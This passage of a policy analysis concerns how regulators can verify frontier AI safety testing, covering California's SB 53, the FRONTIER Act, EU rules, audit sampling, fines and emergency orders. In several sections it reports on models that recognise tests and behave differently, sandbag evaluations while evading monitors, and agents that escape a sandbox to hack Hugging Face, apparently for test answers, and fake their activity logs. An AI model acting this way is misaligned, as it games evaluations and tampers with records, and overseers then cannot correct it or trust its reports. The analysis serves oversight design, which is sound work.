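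Lawmakers then have to decide which changes to a model require a new test. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. Large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide, but smaller ones don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain it anywhere. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the scores OpenAI published for older models at their launch are for the versions it evaluated then, while its newer comparisons may use later versions of the same models.

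Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance; a fresh review after a major release or serious incident; and continuous automated monitoring of the product's behaviour and settings. A statute could also require the developer to log every change to the weights, filters or tools. Each logged change would trigger a short repeat of the tests it might affect, and a full new evaluation only if those scores changed. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have fixed its refusals in November, and SecureBio would have rerun its refusal tests on the final version.

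### When a model recognises a test

Even tests of the right model can mislead if it behaves better when it recognises a test. The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised this part of the card to stress that it measures only what the model writes down. The figures would therefore leave out cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that it had.

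Apollo Research also tested Astra before launch. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo said that because the model recognised tests more often, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. The trend seems to have continued in the next version, which showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

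A related worry is that a model may deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and that its written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show how often it would do so without being told to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

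A pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. A dangerous one passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
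|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 7% |
| Four times in five | 86% | 18% |

In the top row, a pass cuts the officials' estimate from 20% to 7%. In the bottom row, a pass cuts the estimate only to 18%, so the officials learn almost nothing from the test. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the model would probably recognise the repeats as well.

An evaluator can report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be weak reassurance, because the model may sometimes recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Records of ordinary use can also provide evidence. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools, both inside the company and when customers use it, and a regulator could ask for the results. However, those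 records contain customers' private data and are available only after the model is in use.

The problem affects tests of what a model tends to do more than tests of what it can do. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can often reveal it by fine-tuning the model, as UK AISI found in its auditing game, but nobody has an equally good way to reveal a tendency. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is a reason for release decisions to rely less on passes in behavioural tests and more on protections that work even if the model misbehaves, such as isolating it from other systems and limiting what it can access.

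### Results that a firm leaves out

A company can also mislead without publishing false numbers. Suppose a developer treats 60% on a weapons exam as dangerous and runs the exam five times, with slightly different instructions. The model scores 48, 52, 55, 58 and 63. The developer publishes only the first three scores, which average about 52. Those scores are accurate, but someone who reads only the report can't tell that another run exceeded the 60% threshold.

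Detecting selective reporting starts with a complete list of the tests a developer ran. California's law doesn't require one. It makes developers keep the passages they redact, but not records of tests they left out of their documents altogether. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to document their adversarial testing.

A stricter rule could require the developer to register each planned test before running it and number every run in a log that it can add to but not edit. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, and the regulator receives the latest hash every day or so, nobody can delete a run without breaking the chain. The regulator would hold only the hashes, and the prompts and answers could stay with the developer until an auditor wanted to read them.

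An auditor can then use the raw logs to check whether the summary matches the runs. A model may be able to corrupt the logs, however. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked parts of their activity logs. The model under test therefore must not be able to alter the recording system. A determined company could still run a test without logging it, and an auditor would have to look for traces of that test in the records of computing use.

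An auditor can check logged runs by repeating a random sample of them. If the company misreported a fraction f of its tests and the auditor repeats n of them, the chance that all n were reported correctly is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one misreport is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the company misreported 10% of its tests and the auditor repeats 20, that chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

| Share of tests misreported | 20 repeats | 50 repeats | 100 repeats |
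|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a company that misreports 10% of its tests, the auditor needs 29 repeats. At a misreporting rate of 1%, it needs 299. (The formula treats the list of tests as very long. If the company ran 200 tests and misreported 20 of them, repeating 20 different tests would catch it slightly more often, about 89% of the time.)

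The formula assumes that the auditor will recognise a misreport when it repeats the test, which is often untrue. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points between runs. Two honest runs will usually differ by up to about 10 points, so a company could misstate its score by 5 points with little risk that a repeat would expose it. If 10% of results are misreported and the auditor recognises only half of the misreports it repeats, 20 repeats have a 64% chance of catching at least one, instead of 88%.

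A single mismatch may be an honest mistake, so the auditor should ask questions before making an accusation. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after launch because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly.

Random sampling is least effective when a company hides only the result that matters. If one test in 200 shows that a model is dangerous, 20 random repeats have a 10% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore repeat every test that decides the release and a random sample of the rest, without telling the company in advance which tests are in the sample. Some tests, such as a three-month laboratory trial with human novices, take too long to repeat, so the auditor has to work from the original recordings and score sheets.

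### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a test took place outside the log or that a manager left out a bad result. SB 53 protects only those who meet its definition of a "covered employee". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to forbid the disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, but doesn't have to be right.

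If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors each quarter, withholding each report from any director or officer accused in it.

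SB 53 is much narrower than its sponsors first proposed. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) staff listed the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the narrower eligibility. "Illusion" is somewhat too strong for staff employees, because California's general labour law already protects employees who report a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people outside its own definition. An engineer who helped to train a model and reported that the company had published false results would still be protected. An engineer who reports something dangerous but legal has less protection, and SB 53 gives none to contractors, who may include some of the people testing the model.

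A federal proposal would have protected more people. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act covered employees and independent contractors who reported any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would still have left out reports of dangers that broke no federal law.

Whistleblowing is compatible with trade secrecy if the secrets go only to officials. Reports from covered employees in California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected violation of law. A company therefore has little reason to object that a tip to the attorney general will reach its rivals. The bigger weakness is that tips are unpredictable, because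 an honest employee may not know about a hidden result or may stay silent to keep their job.

### The gap in SB 53's definition of an incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a developer can suffer a serious failure and owe the state no report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The test network's only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models got out through an unknown flaw in that service and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing.

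SB 53's reporting duty covers only a "critical safety incident", and the statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

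Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so deception is the only item that could apply. It counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The agents' secret messages and faked logs look at least somewhat like the behaviour the law describes. But a report would also depend on whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which people could argue about for months.

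The state adopted the narrow reading. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the agents later that month. Goyal and colleagues also conclude that the incident triggered no mandatory report. Under such a definition, the developer first judges in private whether an incident qualifies, and officials may never learn that it happened.

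This gap was partly deliberate. The committee's list of late changes to the bill includes limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The emergency office defends the result, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is fair, since minor reports could overwhelm a small office. But a system that requires reports only after someone is hurt will not capture near misses, which are more common and give officials time to act.

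Voluntary disclosure has not been reliable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published accounts of other incidents over the summer, but in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Monitoring matters because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI would apply this duty only to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not another episode that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased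 model escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

A better definition of a reportable incident would depend on what the model did rather than whom it hurt. For example, a developer could have to report whenever a model reached a system that nobody had authorised it to use, obtained credentials without permission or tampered with its own logs. For minor cases, a short notice would be enough unless officials asked for a full account. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so such a notice would reveal few of the company's secrets. *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that the state must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

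### Models that nobody declares

A company that never releases a model has even less to report. California asks large developers for summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that had assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. Its framework must still explain how it manages internal use. Smaller developers do not have to submit these summaries. METR argued in January 2025 that developers should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, but this is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

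The most direct remedy is registration, either through a duty to notify, as in the EU, or a register, as in the FRONTIER Act. Both depend on the company to report itself, and a compute threshold is hard to check from outside because only the developer knows how much compute it used. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider, in recommendations due by January 2027, whether outsiders could verify that the law's definitions are met.

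Some outsiders, such as cloud providers, can see part of the computing a developer uses. A modern AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer renting chips for 100 days would therefore need about 29,000 of them, which a cloud provider would almost certainly notice.

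A reporting duty for cloud providers could use this, but it would not cover developers that own their data centres. A customer could also split the work equally among four providers, each of which would see only a quarter of the total. Separate rounds of training cause the same problem, because California's threshold includes later fine-tuning. A developer that took an existing model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and added 3 × 10^25 would cross the threshold, but its cloud provider would see less than a third of the total.

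Chips could in principle record their own activity. Under one type of proposal, each chip would regularly sign a record of the software it was running and a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later compare a sample of these records with the training runs the company had declared. Chips already in use would need new firmware or replacement, and someone with physical access to a chip might defeat its signatures, as they might with an enclave. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

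| Method | Status, December 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies the regulator of a large model | In force in the EU | A company that stays silent or undercounts its computing |
| Federal register of large developers | Pending, in the FRONTIER Act | Smaller developers, and models that a registered company doesn't mention |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | In force in California for large developers | Models that the company never assessed |
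| Developer reports training runs to the US government | Ended with the repeal of the 2023 order | A company that stays silent |
| Cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs | Proposed by the Commerce Department in 2024 | Domestic customers, private data centres and split workloads |
| Chips record what they compute | Research proposal | Older chips and physical tampering |

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. This would help against smuggling but wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing.

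An auditor inside a company can do a simpler check today by comparing the computing available with the computing used, based on the records that Brundage and colleagues want companies to open. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which gives 9 million chip-days. Its service to customers, declared training runs and logged experiments account for 6 million. The auditor would ask about the other 3 million, which are enough to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Some machines may have been idle or broken, which maintenance records should confirm. The company would have to show its commercially sensitive computing plans only to the auditor.

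## Penalties and powers to stop a release

An auditor who finds a hidden test run or unexplained computing will change a developer's behaviour only if the discovery costs the developer something. For a gain G from breaking a rule, a chance of detection p and a fine F, the condition for deterrence is

p × F > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could skip a government test, launch 21 days early and earn an extra $10 million a day. It would gain $210 million. The fine needed to cancel that gain rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

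| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $210 million |
| 50% | $420 million |
| 20% | $1.05 billion |
| 10% | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | $4.2 billion |

A regulator that sometimes fines honest companies by mistake needs even larger fines. If a compliant developer has a probability q of paying the same fine, complying has an expected cost of q × F, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G. With p at 20% and q at 5%, the fine has to exceed $1.4 billion instead of $1.05 billion. Such mistakes are a real danger when test scores vary between honest runs. SB 53 reduces them by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But a dishonest developer can also claim good faith, so the exemption lowers p as well as q.

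### How large the fines are

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, however long the violation lasts. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include a missing document, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own safety framework. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

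New York also cut its maximum penalties. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), a developer will owe up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets the same two maximum penalties as New York and adds failure to get an audit to the list of violations. After a hearing, a state agency can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that doesn't register. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so Illinois can't fine anyone for a missing audit before then.

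The main penalty sections in all three states cover only large developers. A smaller company that launches a frontier model without the required transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under those sections.

Under the EU's *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and can include refusing access to a model or supplying incomplete or misleading information. The developer can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

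Of the American bills, S. 2938 would set a fine of at least $1 million a day, as LegisLetter notes. The bill sets no maximum. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, $10,000 a day for failing to register, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order.

For scale, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table applies each rule to a single violation lasting 30 days. The EU row assumes annual turnover of $68 billion, four times that quarter's revenue.

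| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Fine for a 30-day violation | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million if repeated | 8 or 23 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, phased in during 2027 and 2028 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million if repeated | 8 or 23 minutes |
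| EU AI Act | In force | Up to about $2 billion | 11 days |
| S. 2938 | Pending | At least $30 million | At least 4 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, most breaches | Pending | Up to $30 million | 4 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Pending | Up to $300 million | 39 hours |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called S. 2938's fine of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". That was plausible when the senators introduced the bill in September 2025, because the fine would have taken nearly 7% of Anthropic's revenue of about $15 million a day. A year later the same fine would take about 0.5%, and even $10 million a day would take only about 5%. Congress would have to keep revising a fixed sum to match such growth.

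Revenue overstates what a company can comfortably pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a fine of $1 million a day would have made that loss about 16% larger, which investors would notice. But a developer that expects to earn an extra $10 million a day by skipping a test would still make more money by skipping it and paying the fine.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, so it grows with the company but lags by a year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, its turnover for the year would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million, which is less than one day's revenue by the autumn of 2026. Basing the fine on the latest four quarters would close most of this gap.

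For a company with turnover of $68 billion, the EU's maximum penalty would offset the $210 million gain in the example if the chance of detection were above about 10%. California's maximum penalty would not offset the gain even if detection were certain.

One advantage of daily fines for an offence that is hard to detect is that they keep growing while the developer hides it. At $1 million a day and a 50% chance of detection, the violation would have to last 420 days before the expected fine matched the gain, or almost six years at a 10% chance. The developer could also argue that leaving a bad result out of a launch-day report was a single event that ended the same day. A statute could prevent this by stating that the violation continues until the developer corrects the report.

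Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing the deadline to respond to its report. The bill sets no specific fine for declining a safeguard that the IVO recommends, and it leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

Fines don't work well against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a penalty larger than its value adds no deterrence. If a model might help someone cause thousands of deaths, officials need a way to keep it off the market.

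### Approval, or a deadline

The two companies with the strongest models have proposed opposite answers. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. On 18 June, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critique under the same title, in which Khan (2026) reproduces OpenAI's text and comments on each provision.

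OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for whatever reason, the developer could launch without penalty.

Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests.

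Khan argues that OpenAI's version is closer to a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" than to a gate. A developer could read CAISI's warning, publish it and launch anyway. Khan accepts that disclosure and later liability may be enough for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo.

The deadline creates another problem when several developers want to launch at once. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes 20 days, and the law allows 30. If four developers submit models on the same morning, the teams finish the first two on day 20 and start the other two, which can launch on day 30 with their tests half done. A developer with a worrying model would have a reason to submit it in a busy week.

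Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In this example, an extra ten days would be enough. The review period should also start only when the developer has supplied everything the evaluator requested. Otherwise, the developer could spend three weeks negotiating over trade secrets and leave CAISI nine days for the test.

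The designs differ most in what happens when the government does nothing.

| Design | If officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The model stays off the market | Anthropic's plan is the closest |
| Test with a deadline | The developer can launch | OpenAI's blueprint |
| Emergency suspension | The model stays on the market | The FRONTIER Act |

Requiring approval before release is the design that deals best with developers' secrecy. A developer that needs permission has to persuade officials that its model is safe enough, so withholding evidence hurts its own case. Under the other two designs, officials need evidence before they can act, and the developer holds most of it. The drawback of approval is that any staff shortage at the agency delays the developer, even when the model is harmless.

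The EU already has a binding power to remove models, although developers don't need permission to launch them. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that doesn't comply faces the 3% fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these measures as the most extreme that the AI Office can require, and notes that the office may open a structured dialogue with the developer first.

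### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act reserves emergency orders for an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary of Commerce could use them to restrict development and internal use as well as sales. A narrow order could, for example, stop a company from offering a model to anonymous customers, or allow sales to continue only with a particular filter on.

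The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate to wait. To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The longest timetable would be as follows.

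| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

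A developer could shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing on the first day. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 31, and the order would lapse a week after the decision. Each renewal of a final order could last up to 90 days and would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order and give the developer all the information it was based on. The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. After that, it could challenge the order only in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to handle the case quickly. It could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The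 order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

To make an order harder to evade, it would also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. It would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer to evade it. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed somebody else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

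The suspension would usually cost a developer more than the fine for ignoring it. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, 45 days without it would cost about $4.2 billion in sales. Defying the order for the same period would cost at most $450 million in civil fines for a single continuing violation. Enforcement would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of prison and a court injunction. The attorney general could get the injunction without proving irreparable harm, which courts usually require.

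The Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the danger were imminent. The bill has no ordinary procedure for stopping a release, so if an IVO found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but could not call the danger imminent, officials would have to rely on the developer to accept the IVO's advice.

### When a developer withholds evidence

If officials suspect a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but its developer refuses to supply a version without safeguards for testing, they would still need adequate evidence to issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The missing test might be the only way to get it. Fining developers for refusing access helps, but is not always enough. The EU sets the same maximum fine for withholding evidence as for breaking the testing rules, so a developer whose records would prove a serious breach might do no worse by hiding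 them.

A statute could let officials presume that any evidence a developer withholds is unfavourable. How fair this is depends on why developers withhold evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If developers of dangerous models withhold evidence 60% of the time, and developers of safe ones withhold it 15% of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal to share evidence raises the estimate to 50%, which justifies more questions but hardly a ban.

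Drawing conclusions from a developer's refusal to provide evidence is fairer when the developer can provide it without exposing trade secrets, such as through a secure enclave or an evaluator working on its premises. Developers of safe models then have less reason to refuse. If only 3% of them still did, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a model is unsafe to 83%.

The presumption should cover only the danger that the missing evidence relates to. If a developer blocks the biology test, officials could presume that the model has crossed the danger threshold for biology and require the matching safeguards, without assuming anything about its hacking ability. The developer could rebut the presumption at any time by allowing the test. S. 2938's ban on deployment is harsher, because it would apply even if the missing item had little to do with the suspected danger.

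### Contracts, signatures and legal protection

Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. Khan considers this one of the blueprint's more enforceable ideas, because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority.

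The ban would partly repair the weakness in OpenAI's deadline. A developer could still launch to the public if CAISI ran out of time, but the ban would cover its unevaluated model, so the developer would have a reason to help CAISI finish. As worded, though, the ban requires only that a model be evaluated, not that it do well. It would also have little effect on a company with few government customers. Khan warns that it could leave agencies choosing from a few established firms if newer ones struggled to get their models evaluated.

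Personal liability falls on an individual, whereas shareholders ultimately bear a corporate fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead official at an IVO would have to sign a statement that its report was accurate and complete. The bill does not require a developer's executives to sign such a statement for a transparency report, and the company would pay the civil fine for any knowing falsehood in it.

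American law already makes the chief executives of listed companies certify their financial reports, and Congress could adapt that rule for AI testing reports. Executives should certify that the report lists every relevant test, that its figures match the logs, and that the company has withheld nothing the evaluator requested. They shouldn't have to certify that the model is safe, because nobody can know that with confidence. An executive who signed such a certificate would have a strong reason to ask the testing team about missing runs. Liability should require knowledge or recklessness, because executives might otherwise put as little as possible in writing.

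Legislators can also reward developers for cooperating, though some proposals require very little in return. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A developer that published both documents and then carelessly ignored its own test results might still escape liability.

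OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" of this kind. Khan replies that the blueprint takes a position without setting a standard, because it doesn't specify what care a developer owes or who may sue. It also leaves open whether following the rules would protect a developer completely or only count as evidence that it had been careful.

Treating compliance as evidence seems the better choice. A developer that gave evaluators full access and acted on their findings could use that record in its defence, but a victim could still show that the developer had been careless in some other way. A developer that hid a test would lose the benefit. Similarly, the European Commission must already consider a company's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. A regulator could also reduce or waive the fine for a developer that reported its own mistake before anyone else found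 it.

### Delay, small firms and political abuse

Developers object that mandatory tests would delay useful products, including tools that defend against cyberattacks. The delay depends on whether the test fits within the normal release schedule. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before launch, so a 21-day government test could have run over the same period. Late changes to the model would have been harder to test in that time, which is why OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

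The objection about small firms is stronger for fines than for tests. The EU limits fines to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €60 million could therefore be fined a quarter of it, compared with only 3% for a much larger company. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine, a start-up with revenue of $60 million over three years could lose all of it for a single violation lasting two months.

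These are maximums, and the EU's rules require proportionate fines. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is unlikely to be small in the usual sense. But Khan warns that audits and evaluations could be a "tollbooth" for start-ups reaching the frontier, depending on where the law sets the threshold and who pays. If the government ran the tests at its own expense, it would remove much of that barrier. Lawmakers could also cap fines for smaller developers as a share of revenue, while keeping the power to suspend a dangerous model from a developer of any size.

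The risk of political abuse is the hardest objection to answer. A government that can block a model could punish a company for criticising it, favour a rival or demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. Khan calls the wish to avoid a single government censor legitimate, but points out that OpenAI's design satisfies it by giving up the only binding way to stop a release.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give reasons in writing, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, with trade secrets redacted. Emergency orders would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration therefore could not use another power to avoid the hearing and time limits.

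Other parts of the procedure leave room for abuse. The Secretary could choose the officer who hears the developer's challenge, and 45 days is a long time to wait for a court when a competitor is about to launch. The written finding needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by publishing none. Congress could require the Secretary to publish those methods before the power takes effect, give the hearing to a judge from outside the department, and let a court review a provisional order within ten days. The model could stay suspended during that review, so protecting the developer in this way would not increase the risk to the public.

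## Who enforces the rules, and how far their authority reaches

The power to suspend a dangerous model is of little use unless someone has tested the model first. In the United States and Europe, CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office are mainly responsible for this testing. Only the AI Office can legally require a model to be tested. All three bodies answer to politicians.

### Tests, money and staff

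CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly 16 a year. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 frontier models since late 2023. These counts are only a rough guide, because an evaluation can mean a week using a chat interface or a month attacking the safeguards.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In a speech reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), MI6 head Blaise Metreweli said UK AISI receives £80 million a year. She compared this with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much.

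Developers now release models quickly enough to strain such budgets. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor on 17 November. If five developers kept up that pace, they would launch 30 models a year. A team that spent 20 business days on each model, the EU code's benchmark, could test about 11 a year, so CAISI would need three teams. With ten people per team at $250,000 each in salary and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the teams would cost $7.5 million of the $10 million. The remaining $2.5 million would have to cover computing, secure premises and everything else the centre does. Ten people is also a small team for testing a model for biological, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks.

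The European Commission says its AI Office employs more than 125 people, but many of them promote AI research or oversee other parts of the AI Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts, so it doesn't need to employ every specialist itself.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has filled in since. An administration has already renamed the centre and could close it just as easily, because no statute gives it permanent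 legal standing.

### Who directs the American tester

In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports this. It relayed an account in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

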